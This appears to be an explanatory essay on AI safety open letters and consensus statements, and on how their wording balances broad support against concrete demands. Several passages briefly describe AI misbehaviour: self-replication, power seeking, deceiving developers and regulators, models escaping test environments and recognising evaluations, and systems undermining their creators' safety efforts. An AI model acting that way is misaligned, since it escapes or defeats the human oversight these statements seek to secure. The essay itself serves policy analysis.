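Zvi places the statement between the two texts of 2023, because its signers demand more than the extinction statement's signers did but don't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI now. Its signers were also more varied than those of either text. They included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Two people who had held off on earlier appeals to pause AI signed this one, and one of them wrote Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*.

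FLI was looking for support from a broad public, whereas the Center for AI Safety had mainly looked for experts, so this range of supporters is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that demands reduce the number of signatures. FLI also seems to have recruited some of the prominent signatories before it circulated the text more widely, judging by what a commenter who had helped to share it privately recalled.

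The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who hadn't signed, to do so. Its reason was that all three had said that they would slow down if they could or that they wished they had more time.

The Red Lines call was more acceptable to senior people at these companies. Its signers include OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. An executive can endorse negotiations over unspecified red lines and still hope that the negotiators will leave the company's plans alone. That hope is much harder to hold when the text prohibits superintelligence, which several of the companies say they are trying to build.

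### Can the definition wait?

In reply to the complaint that FLI hadn't explained how its prohibition would work, Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison supports his view that a demand can come before its definitions. But anyone unsure what the reformers meant could visit a cotton mill and see a nine-year-old at work. Nobody can point to a superintelligence, so people who agree on the word may be imagining very different machines.

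Ball and Tegmark debated the question again in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, which Shapira hosted. Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition, which would probably cover systems that most people want. He feared that in practice officials would allow GPT-6 and decide that GPT-7 was too scary. He also thought that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that a ban would leave this work to one specially approved group, giving it a dangerous monopoly.

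Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Governments could set safety standards, as they do for medicines, and require each company to convince independent experts that its system won't escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. A company that couldn't convince them would have to come back when it could. Ball observed that this was a licensing system and not a ban.

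The medicines comparison fits the statement badly. Companies develop a drug before they apply to sell it, but the signers want to prohibit *developing* superintelligence. Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, fits better, because he says a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Neither regulator waits for strong public buy-in, though. Tegmark's version would avoid the problem of defining superintelligence, but it would drop public buy-in, one of the two conditions the signers asked for.

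## Have signers agreed if they read the words differently?

Tegmark's comparison with medicines suggests that he would accept a licensing system, but other signers of the superintelligence statement probably imagined a plain ban. They all endorsed the same 30 words, but they may not support the same law.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Judges often disagree about basic values but still have to decide cases together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that they do so through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper principles.

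Legislators can also support the same law for different reasons. One may vote to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature. Another may worry about the stability of ecosystems, and a third may hope that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. They don't have to settle who is right before they vote.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about cases. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, called this an incompletely theorized agreement too. He thought people who write a constitution need agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech, while people who live under one need agreement on particular practices.

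People can tell what to do from an agreement only if it is about a particular outcome. A farmer can follow a ban on shooting wolves, but if legislators agree only that nature matters, he can't tell whether he may shoot one. American legislators have often set up regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Someone then has to decide how much of a chemical a factory may put into a river, and Sunstein pointed out that this task goes to people who took no part in the agreement.

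Sunstein's best example of an agreement on outcomes is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but there was no evidence linking small differences in punishment to changes in crime. The members abandoned both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. He admitted that a compromise like this can still be bad, because judges may have passed those sentences out of ignorance or prejudice.

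Sunstein (1995) wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Drafters of short AI statements usually move toward abstraction instead. The signers of the extinction statement agreed only on "a global priority", and like people who agree that murder is wrong, they could still disagree about every case.

### Present harms and future AI

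In 2021, AI policy researchers seemed to fall into two camps. One worried about existing problems, such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, and the other about much more capable future AI. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suspected that people exaggerated this division. They argued that even if it was real, the two camps could use Sunstein's idea to cooperate on particular policies while keeping their own reasons for them.

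They require that the disagreement be intractable and that there be an urgent practical need to act. Both conditions make sense, because people may as well keep arguing if another year of argument would settle the matter or if nothing urgent depends on it.

Stix and Maas also admitted that such an agreement is brittle and may be only a stopgap. Suppose both camps support a law that requires outside testing of AI systems. One wants the testers to catch software that discriminates against job applicants, and the other wants them to catch models that deceive their developers. Neither camp has to concede that the other's worry is more serious. They can campaign together, but they will disagree again when the testers have to divide their budget.

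They warned that an agreement on vague principles could combine the worst of both worlds. Two years later, critics complained that the extinction statement gave existing harms too little weight, which lends this warning some support. The two camps disagreed about priorities, so a sentence about priorities was a poor basis for cooperation, and a law on testing might have been a better one.

### Wording that leaves the action open

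Two flatmates agree to keep the heating at 18 degrees, one to save money and the other to reduce emissions. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, and either of them can check the thermostat to see whether it is being kept. If they instead agree to heat the flat "sensibly", one may mean 16 degrees and the other 21. In that case they have agreed only on a word, and they will discover their disagreement when the weather turns cold.

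If someone picked "sensibly" so that both flatmates would say yes, they used strategic ambiguity, which is wording chosen so that different readers can accept it under different interpretations. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg defended the practice in 1984, when most teachers and researchers in his field recommended clarity. He argued that people in organisations have conflicting goals and that clear messages aren't always the most effective. The Uncertainty Project's *What is the right amount of strategic ambiguity* quotes him saying that people use ambiguity "to foster agreement on abstractions without limiting specific interpretations".

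Eisenberg thought ambiguity could unite people with different views and make it easier for an organisation to change. It also strengthens whatever readers already believe about the speaker, because they interpret the unclear parts favourably if they trust the speaker and unfavourably if they don't. He added that ambiguity helps people keep privileged positions, presumably because nobody can prove they broke a vague promise.

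Signers who read the words differently may not stay united. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) define strategic ambiguity as ambiguity in how people communicate goals, and they caution that the joint action it makes possible may be only temporary.

### What did the economists agree to do?

The economists' statement of July 2026, *We Must Act Now*, is four sentences and 88 words long. In the first three, the signers describe what AI might do. It "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could put many people out of work and also bring "major gains in living standards". The signers don't say how likely any of this is or whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

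The economists' statement attracted signers who expect very different things from AI. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* lists both Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among them. Bengio had also signed the extinction statement, whereas LeCun plays down the existential threat. The economists also disagree about the pace of change. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that AI might give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam and electricity gave them decades. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its enthusiasts claim, although recent breakthroughs have unsettled him.

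Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributes the statement's broad support to its "tight and vague" wording. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signers, including Paul Krugman, whom Axios places on the political left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen, whom it places on the right.

These differences would matter little if all the signers wanted the same thing done. In the last sentence, they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of AI and to build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". Almost anyone can agree to more study, but the signers seem to mean different things by steering.

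Acemoglu wants "a redirection" because he sees AI companies' focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and their employers are presumably among the companies he would have to redirect. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that Bengio said in a separate public statement that he wanted "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Ajay Agrawal talked about redesigning political and economic systems, while his fellow organiser Tom Cunningham asked mainly for a coordinated effort to bring some clarity.

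In noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that he couldn't find a single policy in the text. He feared that the organisers would later publish a second statement with policy proposals, that few people would remember who had signed only the first, and that his name would then support policies he had never seen.

Smith also objected to the one hint he found. He thinks steering AI is basically impossible because inventors can't know how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he couldn't know whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed.

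Smith recognised the idea from a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Acemoglu had said that he helped revise the statement before signing it, so Smith guessed that the line about steering came from him. But Acemoglu hadn't said which part he changed, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the effort, also wants AI to complement people instead of imitating them, so the line could just as well have been in the first draft. Whether or not Smith guessed correctly, he did what Eisenberg would have expected and used his opinion of one signer to interpret a vague word.

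The economist John Cochrane took "steer" in the statement to mean government control, and was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine. A signer who only wanted better statistics could object that Cochrane had misunderstood, but Acemoglu's comments suggest that Cochrane understood at least one signer fairly well.

### The argument over "emerging risks"

Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the letter clause by clause and found much of it too soft. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who had endorsed the letter, answered most of Soares's objections.

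| Wording in the letter | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future thanks to AI "is not guaranteed" | Experts argue over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and nobody would describe a bridge with those odds like this | This is the softest sentence in the letter, and he was sad that it wasn't stronger |
| "To realize AI's potential" | This treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | The objection is too harsh, but "potential upside" would have been better |
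| "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Readers will think that ordinary methods can control AI that improves itself | Such measures are necessary, and the signers don't imply that they are sufficient |
| "Building on work already underway" to monitor new models | The signers are pretending to have the problem under control | They are trying to win over the White House by linking their request to its existing policy |
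| "pace" | This is a weasel word | This is a good word, because it differs from a pause or a shutdown |

The most interesting disagreement between Soares and Mowshowitz is about the words "address emerging risks". Soares suspected readers would think of AI models that had recently broken out of secure test environments and hacked other companies. He thought the signers meant a much worse scenario, in which future AI systems hide their tracks, copy themselves and build automated factories until there is no room left for people. Mowshowitz called the phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought the ambiguity was the right choice.

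Soares proposed different wording, in which society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that "may" already protects a signer from claiming too much, so the rest of the sentence can be blunt. Mowshowitz preferred this version but expected the word "stop" to put off many signers. Nobody tested that, though at least one signer's comments support it. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the letter the first of its kind to be "meaningfully reasonable" but explicitly opposed stopping.

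By Sunstein's standard, the phrase is fine. An employee who fears hacking and one who fears extinction can both want the same tools, just as the legislators can all want to protect the same plant. But judges mainly need a verdict, and it usually matters less whether the public knows each judge's theory of justice. People who sign an open letter often want the public to know what they fear. If readers think the employees are only worried about hacking, the letter hasn't created common knowledge that some of them fear extinction.

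The number of signatures therefore doesn't fully answer Soares's objection. Some signers explained their views in separate comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which leaves little doubt about what he fears. But anyone who reads only the letter won't see these comments. Soares was still glad that the letter existed and called it progress.

### Naming a measure

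A reader can test whether signers have agreed on an action or only on a word by asking whether they would disagree about a concrete measure.

If the US government offered to fund research into how an outsider could check whether a company is training a very large model, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* would have little reason to object, since that is close to what they asked for. A proposal for an international slowdown starting next month would divide them. Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", but Dean Ball, who opposed the prohibition on superintelligence and now works at OpenAI, doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. An indefinite ban would divide the signers even more. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wants the world to have that option, while viemccoy promised to fight any pause that lasts forever.

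The employees agree about developing the tools but not about using them. They were fairly open about this, writing only that society "may need the option to buy time".

*We Must Act Now* has a narrower area of agreement. Few signers would oppose better data on which jobs AI affects, and Brynjolfsson already has a dashboard tracking 4.6 million workers. But if a government subsidized companies that gave up on AGI and built tools to assist workers, Acemoglu would have reason to be pleased and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

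The signers of almost any text are likely to disagree about some policy measure. For example, drivers who all accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour may disagree about whether it should apply to ambulances. The drafters need only test whether signers agree on the next decision they hope to influence. Before publishing, they could ask a dozen likely signers about three possible measures.

If everyone supports that next step, the ambiguity does little harm for now. The employees' disagreement will return once the tools exist, but by then they will know more about how fast AI is advancing, and some may have changed their minds. Sunstein considers this an advantage of incompletely theorized agreements, which leave people room to respond to new facts. The economists' dispute could return sooner, with the first draft law, because their next step after studying the problem is to steer. Officials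 who never signed the statement would then decide what its words require.

Ambiguous wording is also useful to people who don't want what the signers want. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, a case study of a business school, describes "protective ambiguity", in which people appeal to common values to protect particular interests. An AI company that opposes new rules could argue that selling its products faster "benefits society" and cite a statement signed by 16 Nobel laureates.

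*Pacing the Frontier* is worded loosely enough that OpenAI could endorse it without changing its position on when to pace AI. The company agreed that the world would need to do so, but "at some point in the future". It had used almost the same words before the pause letter of 2023, three years before hundreds of its own employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who said they sometimes talk to policymakers, found both July texts extremely useful because such signals give officials cover for a much wider variety of actions. These presumably include some that the signers would hate.

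Drafters can limit differing readings by saying what the words rule out. The US government could tell the employees that it already monitors new models and so is doing what they asked. If they had added that monitoring isn't enough, probably few of them would have objected, since they were asking for new tools. But if Mowshowitz is right that they mentioned the monitoring to please the White House, calling it insufficient might have defeated that purpose.

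## How do AI scientists reach agreement on detailed policy?

A few dozen people in one room can argue over a word until they know what each of them means by it, which hundreds of people signing a letter online can't do. Since 2023, senior scientists from China and Western countries have met five times for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and ended each meeting with a joint statement. These statements contain much more policy than most open letters.

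### Five meetings

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names four conveners: Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Nineteen people signed a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity". The agreement was novel largely because the signatories included scientists from both the United States and China, which compete in AI.

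In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and wrote IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five red lines in about 600 words. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

| Red line | What no AI system may do | Fairly easy to judge | Hard to judge |
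|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or build a system at least as capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Whether a program has copied itself to another computer | Whether engineers who let an AI write most of its successor have "assisted" it |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Almost nothing | What counts as "unduly", since a trading program is supposed to gather money |
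| Weapons | "Substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Which biological and chemical weapons are illegal, because treaties already cover them | How much help is substantial, and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Whether a real attack cost its victims money | How large a loss is serious |
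| Deception | Be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines | Whether a known case of deception concerned one of those lines | Whether there are unknown cases |

Three of the five lines prohibit an ability, so a system that could do serious damage alone through cyberattacks would break one of them even if it had never hacked anyone. This would let a regulator step in before anyone got hurt, but the regulator would need tests that reveal what a system can do. Some AI models now recognise when someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the testing organisation Apollo Research. Apollo didn't consider its own results reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often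 remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

A World Economic Forum council that included Russell later proposed that a good red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. Most of the Beijing lines forbid something obviously unacceptable, but "unduly" is hard to measure. The council admitted that even advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because its effect depends on what the user already knows. The Beijing signatories also knew they hadn't finished, and called for methods to make the lines measurable before any system came close to crossing them.

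The scientists were more definite about enforcement. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, though they gave no numbers. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross the red lines, and both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by one of the organisers, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which didn't commit them to anything.

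The scientists met in Venice that September. In the text published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they asked developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. They also called for international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, and for more research into verification, so that outsiders could check developers' and states' safety claims. According to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, joined the scientists on the second day to discuss how to carry out the proposals. Robinson was one of the 31 signatories.

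In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai thought the Venice text emphasized what needed to be done but was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about, which is an unusual complaint about an AI warning.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people, the subject of the last Beijing red line. The 32 signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked for compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body would help to verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Dan Hendrycks signed this statement two years after keeping all remedies out of the extinction statement.

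In April 2026 the scientists met in London for three days to discuss how criminals and terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their full statement in Chinese and English. The statement contains 12 priorities, six for each danger. Several are specific, such as compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would let suppliers spot someone trying to build a dangerous virus. For models with advanced hacking skills, the signatories wanted tests before release and, where necessary, a delay, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises. They expected attackers with minimal resources to gain, within a year, some of the hacking abilities that only states had possessed.

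The London text is the most detailed about remedies, but it is less strict than the Beijing text about cyberattacks. In 2024 the signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later they wrote that some systems could already carry out operations that had once taken specialists weeks, and they asked developers to control who could use such systems. The London text doesn't contain the term "red line". The two texts address somewhat different dangers, since the London one is mostly about people misusing AI. But a reader who took the Beijing red lines literally would have expected the scientists to say whether a system had crossed one.

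### A plan in a scientific journal

Some of the same people also set out a plan in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper that the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yao, Russell, David Krueger, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Eight of the 25 signed the Beijing statement.

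They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An outsider with access to the accounts could check this spending, although a company might count a lot of ordinary product work as safety.

They also wanted AI companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which specify what a company will do if its system turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. Aircraft makers already do this. The burden of proof would thus fall on the company rather than on regulators.

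Most of the work would fall to governments, which would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, monitor the use of supercomputers, and make developers give outside auditors thorough access from the start of a model's development. They would also hold companies liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would have to be ready to require licences, halt development, and demand security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers.

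People who expect superhuman AI in five years and people who expect it in fifty would normally disagree about rules this strict. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors dealt with this by tying the rules to what AI systems can do. The strict requirements take effect automatically if progress is fast and relax if it is slow, so a sceptic can accept them even if she doubts they will apply soon. They argued that safety cases are politically workable for the same reason, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much.

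"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" doesn't settle what the field thinks. It calls itself a "short consensus paper", but its abstract says there is a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

### Why a small group can agree on more

The calculation of how many signatures each extra clause loses applies to people who can only accept or refuse a finished text. At a drafting meeting, someone who dislikes a clause can ask the others to change it. Resolving her objection may take an hour and make the text less precise, but she may still sign.

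Discussing a draft as a group works only with few people. If each of 24 participants speaks for ten minutes, one round takes four hours. With 1,000 participants, it would take almost seven days without a break. Even 24 people can't write much from scratch in the time they have. The Beijing group discussed and finished its statement on the first of two days, so somebody had probably brought a draft.

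Drafters also save time by reusing earlier texts. Six people, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025. They had already argued about red lines in Beijing, so in Venice the group could refer to the Beijing list and focus on how developers should prove they respect it. The request for a third of research budgets appears in both the Science paper and the Beijing statement.

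The organisers invited a few dozen people, and nobody else could sign, so the short lists of names don't show that detail drives people away. To measure that effect, one would have to know how many people came to a meeting and then refused to sign.

The conveners could also choose people who already shared their worry. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but doesn't share their fear of AI, isn't on any of the first four lists. If he had attended the Beijing meeting, the group might have needed much more time to agree, or agreed on much less.

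An open letter can be fairly detailed and still attract hundreds of scientists, as the containment letter of October 2026 did. Its signatories came from 34 countries, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The topic was narrow and already in the news, so the drafters had less to explain than the Beijing group did.

### A larger group that left out regulation

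In April 2025, over 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should work on. They came from universities, government institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains how the group produced a long technical report. A committee of eight wrote a draft from existing research agendas and sent it to everyone who would attend. The committee then revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments.

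The committee limited the report to technical research, excluding research on AI policy. The report covers that technical research in great detail, with sections on how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, how to monitor them after release, and how auditors could examine a model without being able to steal it. But a company can agree that better audits deserve research and still oppose a law requiring it to be audited.

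The participants also had a reason to agree in what Song and colleagues call areas of mutual interest, where competitors benefit from cooperating. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, but they share safety information because a crash hurts both. Likewise, a method for detecting a dangerous model might give its inventor little advantage over competitors, while sharing it might protect them all from a public backlash.

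A second meeting in May 2026 drew over 100 people from 13 countries. In the new edition, Bengio and colleagues still call the result a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but they come closer to policy than they did in the first. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They also write that better methods aren't enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers to account, though they don't say which incentives. They added a guide for people who fund research or set standards, which sorts the research priorities by policy area, from child safety to biological weapons.

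### What experts say when nobody asks for a signature

Surveys can show whether scientists who weren't invited to a meeting would support particular measures. Unlike letters, they let respondents reject one measure and still support the rest.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits to rate 50 things that companies trying to build AGI might do. They received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few weeks before the extinction statement appeared. On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Several practices had the support of 98 per cent, including outside audits of models, tests for dangerous abilities and risk assessments before release.

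So Hendrycks could probably have added one well-chosen measure to the extinction statement without losing many experts of this kind. A long list would have been riskier. If objections were independent, a person who rated all 50 practices would have had more than a nine in ten chance of disagreeing with at least one.

The respondents also supported a conditional pause, a month after the pause letter had divided the field. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), they gave an average of 1.6 to the statement that a company should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities. The company employees among them averaged 1.4 and the others 1.9, though the difference could be due to chance. Unlike signing the pause letter, agreeing with this statement didn't require believing that it was already time to stop.

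Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. Respondents could support outside audits without saying who should carry them out, how much the auditors should see, or what should happen if a model failed. The survey also left open which government body companies should notify before deploying a powerful model, and support for notifying one was much weaker, at 0.9. The sample was small and probably leaned towards experts the researchers already knew.

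When the researchers asked what was missing from their list, respondents suggested 50 more practices, only two of which came from more than one person. The experts readily agreed with measures someone else had written, but they would have written very different lists themselves. This is another reason a group needs a draft before it starts to negotiate.

Later survey results are more cautious. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports experts' ratings of how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed on the most popular measures for all four. This is well below the earlier 98 per cent, but the questions differ, since an expert may want companies to adopt a measure and still doubt that it will be enough.

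*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants ranked dangers and judged who should deal with them, but did not vote on particular laws. They placed most of the responsibility on the leading AI developers and on governments and other governing bodies. They also thought that several risks would still have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even after pragmatic countermeasures. Someone who believes that may well support audits but consider them far from sufficient.

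### Thirty-four principles with broad support

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is much longer than most statements that appeal to a broad public. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes: human control, the concentration of power, the human experience, personal liberty and corporate accountability. An outsider could check whether at least some of these have been met, such as the signers' demands for a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

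Supporters of the 34 principles include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and several religious organisations. Bengio and Russell also endorsed them. This is a counterexample to the rule that broad support requires a short text. If each principle had put off a random tenth of the people invited, fewer than 3 per cent would have signed.

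The objections were probably far from random. The signers disagree about taxes and abortion, but they seem to share a distrust of large AI companies, and most of the known items on the list would mainly offend those companies. A long list can also attract signers by including something each group wants. An actors' union has an interest in labels on AI-generated content, while a religious group may care more about denying machines legal personhood. Each may accept items it cares little about in return for the one it wants, as legislators do when they trade votes.

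The declaration has politically broad support, but Dawn names no head of a leading AI company among its supporters. The organisers didn't need one, because they wanted to show that the public was united against the companies' current course. The Center for AI Safety wanted company heads to sign its 2023 statement, and few of them would have signed a demand for their own criminal liability. The chief executive of Zhipu AI signed the five prohibitions in Beijing, but nobody there had proposed criminal liability for executives.

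## What do employees of AI companies ask for in their letters?

The scientists who met in Beijing had no way to make a company obey their red lines. Employees have more power, because a company can't train a model without them. Since 2023 they have written several public letters, sometimes asking for narrower things than outsiders usually do.

Employees of an AI company can know things that outsiders have to guess. A researcher may know which safety test her team skipped last month, or which clause in her contract stops her from telling anyone. She can ask her managers to drop that clause, while an outsider might only ask for "more transparency". Her managers could change the contract in an afternoon, whereas a government would probably have to pass a law. If they refuse, she and her colleagues can stop working or join a competitor, and a company that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists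 has to take that seriously.

Employees lose most of these advantages when they ask for something their employer can't do alone, such as slowing down the whole industry. They know much less about what competing companies are doing, and their managers have no authority over those companies.

### A threat to leave OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive with little explanation. Within days, most of the staff had signed a letter in which they told the whole board to resign and to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. The signers wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them, if the board refused.

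About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who sat on the board and had voted to dismiss Altman.

Anyone who followed the news could check whether the board had complied. The signers got nearly everything they wanted. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors left, although Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The signers weren't warning about AI. Some observers suspected that the directors had acted out of concern for safety, and if so, the staff used their power against caution. Many employees also hoped to sell shares soon, and those shares would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. The episode therefore shows how hard it is for a company to resist nine-tenths of its staff, but not that as many would threaten to leave to secure a safety measure that might cost them money.

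### Four principles for people who speak up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published the Right to Warn letter. Seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories argued that as long as governments didn't oversee AI companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking out.

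They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away money or shares that people had already earned.
2. It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to bring concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let them raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
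4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern had failed.

The signers didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because someone who fears biased software and someone who fears extinction can both use an anonymous channel. An outsider could partly check whether a company had complied by reading its contracts and policies, but it would be much harder to find out whether a manager had quietly denied a critic a promotion.

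OpenAI had conceded one important point before the letter appeared. In May 2024, journalists revealed that people leaving the company risked losing their shares unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from those promises. In October it published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The youth-led advocacy organisation Encode (2025) sponsored a Californian bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the bill became law that autumn.

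The 13 signers can't take credit for the change in May. Journalists and legislators kept pressing for similar protections afterwards, so it's hard to tell how much effect the letter had. None of the leading companies seems to have accepted the fourth principle, which would require them to tolerate employees publishing their confidential information.

### When each company fears that the other will give in

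In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with the letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wrote that the military was trying to get their companies to accept what Anthropic had refused, and asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. The organisers verified signatures but let people stay anonymous.

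The employees argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

To see when that is true, suppose that Google's leaders dislike the Pentagon's terms but don't want to lose the work to OpenAI. They might score the possible outcomes like this:

| | OpenAI refuses | OpenAI accepts |
|---|---|---|
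| Google refuses | 3 | 0 |
| Google accepts | 2 | 1 |

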